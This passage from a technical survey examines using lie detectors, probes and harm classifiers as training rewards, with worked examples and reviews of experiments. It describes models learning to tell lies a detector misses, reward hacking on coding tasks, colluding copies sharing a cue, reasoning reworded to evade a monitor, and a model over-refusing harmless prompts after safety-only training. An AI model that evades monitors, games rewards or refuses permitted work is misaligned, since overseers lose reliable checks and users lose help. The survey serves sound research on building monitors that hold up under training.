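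Role separation also requires an outcome for every task, including those the critic rejects. If rejected tasks never run and the developer scores only the approved ones, the critic can lower its total penalty by rejecting tasks that are hard to predict. The hospital had the same problem. One way to get the missing outcomes would be to run a random sample of rejected tasks in a safe test environment.

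### A score used as a ceiling

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits to AI development based on perplexity (a proper score) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

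Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the power of the average log score per token, and lower is better for both measures. A model needs good predictions to get a low score reliably on fresh text, but a model with good predictions can easily get a higher score. Suppose one token has a 90% chance of coming next and another has a 10% chance. Reporting these probabilities gives an expected log score of 0.325, and flattening them to 80% and 20% raises it to 0.362. A developer required to keep the score above 0.35 could publish the second figure, then undo the flattening and use the better predictions.

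A proper scoring rule therefore gives no protection when someone benefits from a bad score. A score below the limit shows that a model has crossed it, but a model that scores above the limit may have crossed it too. Developers have normally wanted low perplexity, so their past figures are more trustworthy than figures published under such a limit would be.

Even without deliberate flattening, the number depends on how developers measure it. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if a passage has a total log score of 120, the average is 1.0 over 120 tokens but 0.75 over 160. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the developers also test on different private collections of code.

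Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan values the log score as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning after their initial training on text. Developers can shift it through their choices about training and test format. And a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The figures for several OpenAI models illustrate the first point:

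| Model | Log score after initial training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log score but differ by 15.5 points on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A ceiling between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

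In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if perplexity were capped. Among open-weight reasoning models whose initial training had reached the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

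## Why a monitor's accuracy does not make it a sound reward

A proper score compares a report with an outcome. Researchers use such a score to build a probe, so the probe's output can be a good estimate of the chance that an answer is a lie. But when a developer rewards a model for the probe's output, the reward is calculated without checking whether the answer was a lie, and the probe's accuracy on old answers is weak evidence of what the reward will produce.

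### From fitting a probe to rewarding a policy

When researchers fit a probe by logistic regression, the probe is the forecaster. It outputs a probability s that an answer is a lie, and the log score compares s with the outcome, which is a human label.

When the developer uses 1 − s as a reward, the policy is an author. Its expected reward on prompt x is

Σ π(y | x) · (1 − s(x, y)),

summed over all possible answers y. This is an average of scores over answers that the policy itself picks, and nothing in it depends on whether y is true. The sum is highest when the policy always gives the answer with the lowest s.

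Even a perfectly calibrated probe can be an unsound reward. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 labelled answers a 1% chance of being a lie, and ten of them are lies. A policy that learns to write only answers like those ten will lie every time, and every lie will still score 1%.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce better language models. One likely reason is that accuracy is an average over a fixed set of pairs, while training moves the language model towards answers outside that set.

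### What a missed lie earns

Suppose a lie that the detector misses earns 2, the truth earns 1, and a caught lie earns −1. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used these payoffs in an experiment where cheap labellers preferred unflagged lies. A careful labeller reviews every flagged answer and gives truthful ones their usual reward, so false alarms don't change the payoffs. Only the detector's true positive rate (TPR), written t below, matters here.

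A policy that lies without regard to the detector expects

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is more than 1 only if t is below 1/3. Even a mediocre detector with a TPR of 40% makes this kind of lying unprofitable, and at 90% it earns −0.7.

A policy that can find lies the detector misses gets a reward of 2 every time, so it gains from lying at any TPR below 1. Raising the TPR from 90% to 99% makes these lies rarer but doesn't reduce the reward for each one. On-policy training is also a good way of finding them, because the policy tries several answers to each prompt. If the detector caught each lie independently with 90% probability, 22 different lies in answer to one question would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that it missed.

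Most policies will fall between these extremes. Suppose a detector catches 99% of outright falsehoods but only 20% of half-truths, and nine in ten lies in the validation set are outright falsehoods. Its true positive rate is 91%, yet a policy that tells only half-truths has an expected reward of 2 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. Training therefore depends on the detector's true positive rate for the lies the policy can learn to tell, which may be far below the average. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

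### What a KL penalty adds

With a KL penalty of weight β, the policy that maximizes the training objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The reward for a missed lie is one point higher than for the truth, so training to this optimum multiplies the odds of a missed lie relative to the truth by e^(1/β). That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's default, and 2.7 at β = 1. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical reference model that lies 1% of the time, with a detector that catches 90% of its lies.

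| | Truth | Caught lies | Missed lies | TPR on the policy's lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Trained, β = 1 | 99.6% | 0.12% | 0.27% | 31% |
| Trained, β = 0.2 | 87% | almost 0 | 13% | almost 0 |
| Trained, β = 0.1 | 4% | almost 0 | 96% | almost 0 |

With the strongest penalty, training reduces lies from 1% to 0.4% of answers, although missed lies nearly triple. With the weakest penalty, the model lies almost all the time and completely evades the detector.

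Under a KL penalty, accuracy matters again, because the policy starts from the rate at which the reference model writes missed lies. At β = 0.1, a TPR of 99% would reduce the final share of missed lies from 96% to 69%, and a TPR of 99.9% would reduce it to 18%. Cutting the monitor's miss rate tenfold cuts the final odds of a missed lie tenfold, while doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts them about 150-fold. But a stronger penalty also limits the useful changes that training was meant to make. These shares describe the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

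### Rewards that cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when improving a policy on one reward can never make it worse on another. They call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

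This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. In the lie example, suppose the true reward is 1 for the truth and −1 for any lie. Moving one percentage point of probability from the truth to lies the detector misses raises the detector's reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.02.

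Considering only policies that already do well, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward can be paired with another reward so that the pair is unhackable and the second is neither useless nor equivalent to the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line.

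A cleaning robot illustrates the difference between the two theorems. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 point each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this reward is unhackable. If it can also act at random, the pair of rewards becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 on the robot's reward and 1 on the true one. A language model's answers are always partly random, so the theorem about open sets is more relevant.

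Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a reward is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never moves from one to the other. They say this definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The looser definition applies only to rewards that correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a reward is hackable if maximizing it leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

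The detector in the table fails this test too. Its reward has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward over the reference model's answers. Yet the policy that maximizes the detector's reward lies every time, and the true reward falls from 0.98 to −1.

The harm also depends on how well the policy can search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless that reward contains an astronomical amount of information about the true one. A less capable agent can improve on the status quo with a much cruder reward. A monitor that is safe to use as a reward for one model may therefore be unsafe for a stronger one.

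### Heavy-tailed errors

Some rewards are so wrong about a few outputs that a KL penalty gives almost no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does under a power law.

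If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, some policy provably has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. Such a policy can work by slightly raising the probability of outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A policy could raise the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which adds about 15 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.15. Or it could give rewards above a million a probability of one in 100,000, which also adds about 15 but at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

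If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the reference model, however high its reward. This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

The reassuring theorem does require V and X to be independent. If they are also both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

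An error that averages zero at every true value isn't enough. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is otherwise zero. Nearly all outputs with extremely high rewards are then mediocre ones with lucky errors. Selecting for ever higher rewards brings the expected true value to 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but among the mediocre outputs, those near 1 need the least luck.)

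A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case. With rewards between −1 and 2, a KL divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average reward by less than 0.04. A probe's probability is also bounded, but its log-odds are not, so a developer who used them as the reward would lose this guarantee. Even with a bounded reward, a policy can still exploit the lies a detector misses. In the table, the policy trained at β = 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 6.4 and lies 96% of the time. The detector's errors there are also far from independent of whether an answer is true, because it overrates only lies.

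Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found rewards that looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They couldn't search all possible sequences, so rarer and larger errors may exist. Other researchers had already seen true quality fall when they optimized reward models too hard, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value, rather than heavy tails, causes the decline.

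### Stand-ins for the missing outcome

If the problem is that the reward doesn't depend on the outcome, a developer could look for a substitute for the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, studied this for forecasts about distant events, such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They score the forecast immediately against a stand-in z, such as an adjusted average of other people's forecasts. Under squared error, the best report is the average value of the stand-in, E[z]. If E[z] equals the true probability p, whatever p is, honesty is the best strategy. If z is on average 0.1 too high, the best report is also 0.1 too high. So the score is strictly proper exactly when the stand-in is unbiased, even if it is very noisy.

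Witkowski and colleagues tested the idea on 5,728 geopolitical forecasts by 426 people. In place of real outcomes, they scored each forecaster against the average forecast pushed towards 0 or 1, so that an average of 70% became about 84%. These scores predicted which forecasters would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did. They note that the average is slightly biased in practice but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. Reinforcement learning, however, can exploit a bias by trial and error.

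The guarantee also fails if the model can choose which cases it is scored on. Suppose it picks an answer and states its confidence, and the developer uses the joint score from earlier, which is the Brier score plus a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. An AI judge's verdict stands in for the truth:

| Kind of answer | Actually correct | Judge accepts | Best stated confidence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
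| Plain | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Clumsy | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.91 |
| Polished | 40% | 90% | 90% | 0.19 |

If clumsy answers are five times as common as polished ones, the judge accepts 40% of the two kinds combined, so its verdicts are unbiased at both levels of true accuracy. A forecaster who is given random answers and knows only their true chance of being correct scores best by reporting that chance. But a model that writes its own answers scores best by writing polished ones and claiming 90% confidence, although only 40% of them are correct. To prevent this, the judge would have to be unbiased for every kind of answer the model can learn to produce.

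### Peer prediction

Another possible stand-in is the answer of a second model. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a method called peer prediction, which economists designed to reward people for honest answers that nobody can check. One model, the source, answers a question. A small expert model then estimates the probability of another model's answer, the target, both with and without seeing the source's answer. The source earns

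ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

so it gains by giving an answer that helps predict the other one. The expert earns log scores for its own predictions, with the target's answer as the outcome.

Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer "yes" or "no", and two models each have a belief about the answer that is right 80% of the time, independently of each other. If both report honestly, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The table gives the source's expected score when the expert knows this figure.

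| Behaviour | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Both models are honest | 0.066 |
| The source always says "yes", the target is honest | −0.069 |
| The source says the opposite of what it believes, the target is honest | −0.205 |
| Both say the opposite of what they believe | 0.066 |
| Both say "yes" if the question has an even number of words | 0.307 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model gains by lying while the others are honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof assumes that all models and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers relate. When those beliefs differ, they prove that the result holds approximately for a large and diverse pool, provided that everyone's beliefs are drawn independently from one population and don't differ too much.

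The last two rows show what these theorems leave out. Two models that both lie do as well as two honest ones, and two that follow a shared cue do much better. The theorem assumes that a model bases its report only on its private answer, so the shared cue doesn't contradict it. Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. It is a serious concern for AI because developers often run many copies of one model, and copies could easily pick up the same cue.

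To test the method in training, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, and the model recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet the method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The result is encouraging for weak supervision, but the training was off-policy, so the model could not try out new answers against the score. Also, only one of the four models that supplied answers was told to deceive, which made honest answers good predictors of the others.

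### Correcting one model with another

A second model can also reveal miscalibration without any labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model assigns a probability of 10% to half of a set of events and 70% to the other half. A weaker model, which the developer knows is calibrated, assigns 50% to every event. Half of the events must therefore happen, but the strong model's probabilities average 40%, so it can't be calibrated.

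The smallest correction that removes the contradiction changes the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. This improves its expected Brier score by exactly 0.01, whatever the true probabilities in the two groups, as long as they average 50%. Kong and colleagues prove that when, and only when, the two models can't both be calibrated, there is a correction guaranteed never to hurt and sometimes to help. If the weaker model had forecast 40% every time, it would have given no grounds for a correction.

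In their experiments, the strong models were chat models with about 8 billion parameters. The references were the same models before chat training, which were less accurate but mostly better calibrated. On one set of exam questions, Ministral's expected calibration error fell from 0.166 to 0.022. Llama's fell only from 0.253 to 0.134, while a standard correction that used labels reduced it to 0.036.

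This procedure keeps both models fixed. If a developer instead trained the strong model to avoid contradicting the weaker one, the strong model could succeed by using the base-rate trick again and reporting 50% for everything.

### Questions the evaluator cannot check

The stand-ins so far concern single rewards. A broader problem is how to train a model to report what it knows even when its developers can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. An honest model gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable.

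Their theorems concern robustly capable models, which earn the highest possible expected reward however the environment changes. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. This is the same problem as the missed lie, because a false answer earns more than the truth wherever the evaluator predictably gets the truth wrong. Random mistakes are less harmful because a model can't learn when they will happen.

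Even perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee an honest model. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every training example as correct or faulty code, but would miss subtle faults in some other code. An honest model, which reports the faults it detects, would earn the same reward throughout training as a simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference between equally capable models may produce the simulator, though they give no probability for this. Real training methods may favour one of the two, perhaps because it is simpler to learn, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will be the honest model.

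The formal model makes some optimistic assumptions, such as that developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning to both.

Friedl and colleagues also explain why scoring rules don't solve the problem. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster for honesty each time it reports, but developers need a model that stays honest in use, when it is no longer rewarded. They add that no scoring rule elicits the most likely value, though this is true only for values on a continuous scale.

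The impossibility result covers only training that depends on a model's behaviour. A probe reads activations, so it might distinguish an honest model from a simulator even when their answers are identical. But once the probe's score becomes the reward, the policy can also learn to produce activations that the probe misclassifies.

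## What happened when detectors were used in training

Researchers have trained models on scores from lie detectors, toxicity probes, harm classifiers and AI judges. Some of the models behaved much better, while others lied in nine out of ten replies and rarely set off the detector.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Cundy and Gleave's experiment used the payoffs from the previous section, where an undetected lie earns more than the truth. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background information for the model, a question about that information, and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the background. In one conversation, a company's finance chief asks an entertainment app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The background mentions a glitch that recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply admits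 this, and the deceptive one denies that anything unusual happened.

They used 5% of the labelled examples to fit a probe to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight chat model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on the other examples. They varied its threshold to change the true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it flagged. The TPR was about 68% when the probe wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. The probe affected training only through the labels, by determining which replies a careful labeller reviewed.

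Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these labels in two ways. In the on-policy version, the policy wrote eight replies to each prompt and learned from a reward model's scores. The off-policy version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. For each pair, DPO in its standard form minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy favours the preferred reply more strongly than the reference model does.

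GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive. In a check, its judgments matched human labels 91% of the time. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

| Training | Detector's TPR on the dataset | Replies that were lies | Detector scores after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% | Close to those of truthful replies |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, but many well above truthful replies |
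| Off-policy | 82% | 15% | Raised, although most replies were true |

The results of on-policy training changed abruptly with the detector's true positive rate. Above about 90%, the models were mostly honest, but below about 75% they lied in more than 85% of replies. Indiscriminate lying would earn less reward than honesty at most of these lower rates, so the models had probably learned which lies the detector missed.

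With off-policy training, lying rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% of replies at realistic TPRs. At a TPR of 80%, the labelling odds given earlier imply that a model that lied as often as the labels favoured lies would lie in about 24% of its replies. The off-policy models were fairly close to this pattern. They seem to have learned the labellers' overall preference but not much about the detector's errors.

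The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was near 70%, models trained on-policy with a KL coefficient (β) below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90% of replies, but lying almost disappeared as β increased. At a TPR near 90%, β made much less difference. The penalty could help only because the reference model was fairly honest.

A high TPR produced honest models even though a missed lie still had the highest payoff, partly because the reward model had few missed lies to learn from. In a variant where Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model directly on the payoffs, it recognized about 70% of missed lies at a TPR of around 60%, about 35% at a TPR of 88%, and almost none near 100%. A reward model that can't distinguish missed lies from caught ones has no basis for rewarding the missed ones. This protection could weaken with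 more data or a better reward model, and the variant did generally produce more lying at the same TPR.

### Which tests the lie detector passed

The detector fails the incentive test at every TPR below 100%, because undetected lying scores best. For the model trained at a TPR of 57%, it also fails the probability test. Half the replies in the dataset are lies, so the detector passed about 43 lies for every 100 truthful replies, and about 30% of the replies it passed were lies. After training, it passed nearly every reply, and 93% of them were lies.

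The detector did better on the separation test. Many of the model's lies scored well above truthful replies to the same prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. The model had evaded detection without making the detector's scores useless, but it had probably degraded the detector somewhat, since its lies looked less distinct from the truth than the dataset's lies did. Cundy and Gleave give no AUROC for the trained model, and they took the truthful replies for comparison from the dataset because the model wrote so few of its own.

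The off-policy model was far more honest, but lowering the threshold would have worked less well for it. Its truthful replies also had raised scores, so a lower threshold would have flagged many of them.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. With the KL divergence held constant, larger models told fewer undetected lies. At a TPR of 99%, these fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The researchers hadn't known in advance whether size would help, because a probe can separate lies from truth more cleanly in a larger model, but a larger reward model might also learn more about the probe's errors.

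Even 14% is surprisingly high for such a detector. If it still caught 99% of lies, it would miss a lie in at most 1% of replies, even if every reply were a lie. So if the researchers counted misses at the training threshold, either the detector caught a much smaller share of the trained models' lies or GPT-4o mislabelled many honest replies as lies.

The results also depended on which data the probe was fitted on. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat, a probe fitted on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of truthful replies for Llama, while probes fitted on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% with the DolusChat probe to between 43% and 67% with the others. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on its own replies but fitted the probe on text from other models. When set to catch a high share of lies, this probe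 flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Sending that many replies to a careful labeller would eliminate the method's savings.

A cheaper version rejects every flagged reply without review. It worked about as well as the full method in these experiments, where false alarms were rare. But in an earlier trial by Cundy and Gleave, one model trained this way lied much more when the detector's true positive rate was 95%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

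### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) put probe scores directly into the reward. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, and wanted Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims by searching the web, then fitted probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for rewards from Gemini.

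Two monitoring probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is false. When they flag a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two reward probes then grade the retractions and corrections. The full reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic, so gibberish gets little reward even if its probe score is high.

Training was on-policy, but the researchers computed the reward by running the trained model's outputs through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. Changes inside that model could therefore affect the reward only by changing those outputs.

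The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false claims) than the original model. This figure includes extra computation at answer time, when the model wrote 32 versions of each retraction or correction and the reward probes helped choose one. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from placing the corrections and retractions in the text, which made the claims that followed more accurate.
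- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions resolving the errors they addressed.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the untrained model got a 24.9% reduction when its own corrections were placed in the text. Much of the 35 points may therefore not come from training. The 10 points are better evidence that training changed the model's behaviour. The trained model also made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not improve just by making fewer claims.

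Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes still worked by using them to choose among 32 candidate corrections and retractions, reading the activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. The chosen candidates resolved errors about equally often with either model's activations. This suggests that training hadn't disturbed the activations the probes rely on, at least in the single run the researchers tested. The result is weaker evidence about the separation test, because this check didn't compare the probes' accuracy on text written before and after training.

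On the trained model, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false (their precision), but the probes caught only 56% of the model's false claims (their recall, or TPR). The model properly corrected or retracted 58% of the false claims the probes caught, so about a third of all its false claims got a proper response. Before training, the probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94, but Gemini had marked out the claims for it. In use, another probe has to find the claims, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether training made the monitoring probes worse.

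Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation. If Gemma had learned to write false claims that Gemini accepts, the measured hallucination rate would have fallen even if Gemma made just as many false claims. The researchers checked samples by hand, which makes this less likely, but evaluation by an independent grader would be stronger evidence.

### Toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried to make a small model respond less toxically to toxic online comments. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B with no alignment training. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's replies, which a text classifier had labelled as toxic or not.

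In the first experiment, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments before training. DPO then treated the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. A comparison experiment used the text classifier in place of the probe.

The second experiment put the probe's score directly into the loss. The model learned to predict the text of toxic comments, with the loss

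−log π(x) + λ · s(h),

where x is the comment, h is the model's average activation while processing it, s is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity, and λ was 1. This puts more direct pressure on the activations than a reward does, because the training algorithm calculates how each change to the model would affect the probe's output.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of the probes used in training |
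|---|---|---|
| None | 22–23% | |
| DPO with the text classifier | 11% | |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.977 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.987 |
| Toxic comments, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 |

DPO reduced toxicity, and the probes could still distinguish toxic replies afterwards. Probes kept out of training also remained accurate. With the probe in the loss, the AUROC fell slightly and toxicity barely changed. Wehner and Fritz think the scores fell overall but stayed in much the same order. If so, the model partly evaded the probes without degrading them much, and a new threshold would restore most of their accuracy.

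The evidence is thin because each model was trained only once and toxicity was measured on 100 replies, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The same text classifier labelled the probes' training data and measured the final toxicity, which favors the model trained on that classifier. Toxicity is also easy to recognize in text, so these results may not apply to deception.

### Harm classifiers as rewards

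The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a harm classifier from the developers of the Qwen models and an experiment that used it as a reward. On seven sets of labelled replies, the classifier's 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.70 to 0.93 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The developers trained Qwen3-4B on-policy with a reward of 1 for each reply the classifier labelled safe and 0 for any other. They then tested the model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, grading it with two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, rather than the classifier used in training.

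| Reward | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Harm classifier only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Harm classifier, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The model trained only on the classifier clearly failed the incentive test, because it became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones.

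The combined reward corrected this. It starts with a helpfulness score from another reward model, but caps the reward at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe reply. The trained model was safer than the original and refused less often. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar approach. For sensitive requests, it gives 0.5 for a safe reply and another 1.0 for answering instead of refusing.

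After training on the combined reward, 13.5% of the model's replies were unsafe according to Qwen3-235B, but only 1.9% were according to WildGuard. Both graders found a large improvement, but their figures don't show whether Qwen3Guard still separates harmful replies from harmless ones as well as it did before.

In another version, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the classifier had to judge both the reasoning and the answer safe. The results were similar. But training on visible reasoning can make it less useful for monitoring. Cundy and Gleave cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI researchers penalized reasoning that revealed plans to cheat. The reasoning then changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

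### Random errors and learnable errors

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks whose rewards contained loopholes. In the main task, the model could get full marks on programming problems without solving them. They penalized the model whenever a probe or an AI judge flagged a reply. They applied the probe to the model being trained rather than to a frozen copy, and ran each setup ten times with the training data in a different order each time.

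The model still learned to cheat in most runs with the basic versions of both monitors. To test how much accuracy mattered, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so they had no pattern for the model to learn, unlike the real monitors' errors.

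A monitor with random errors can work because it can still make cheating earn less reward on average than honest attempts. The model earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and lost 3 when the monitor flagged it. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. Honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time and were falsely flagged 10% of the time, but they earned about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average.

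Static tests also poorly predicted which AI judge would work best. Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. In a different task, where the reward encouraged the model to include many details in biographies, a probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in the data used to fit it but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model was trained.

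Training could damage a probe even when it improved behaviour. Wong and colleagues found that, on the same replies, the basic probe's scores averaged 0.24 lower in the trained model than in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. A probe fitted on examples of this kind of cheating was much better at suppressing it. But when the researchers changed the order of the training data, its scores still fell by 0.32, so they no longer meant the same thing as before training.

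Heavier penalties suppressed cheating better but tended to lower the probe's scores more. Discarding flagged replies instead of penalizing them prevented the drop in scores, although the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better monitors for two other tasks, with lower thresholds, easier training problems and a stronger judge. In the biography task, the improved judge cut the hallucination rate by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while the improved probe cut it by 9 points.

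### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Where the score was read | On-policy or off-policy | KL penalty | Detector accuracy | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
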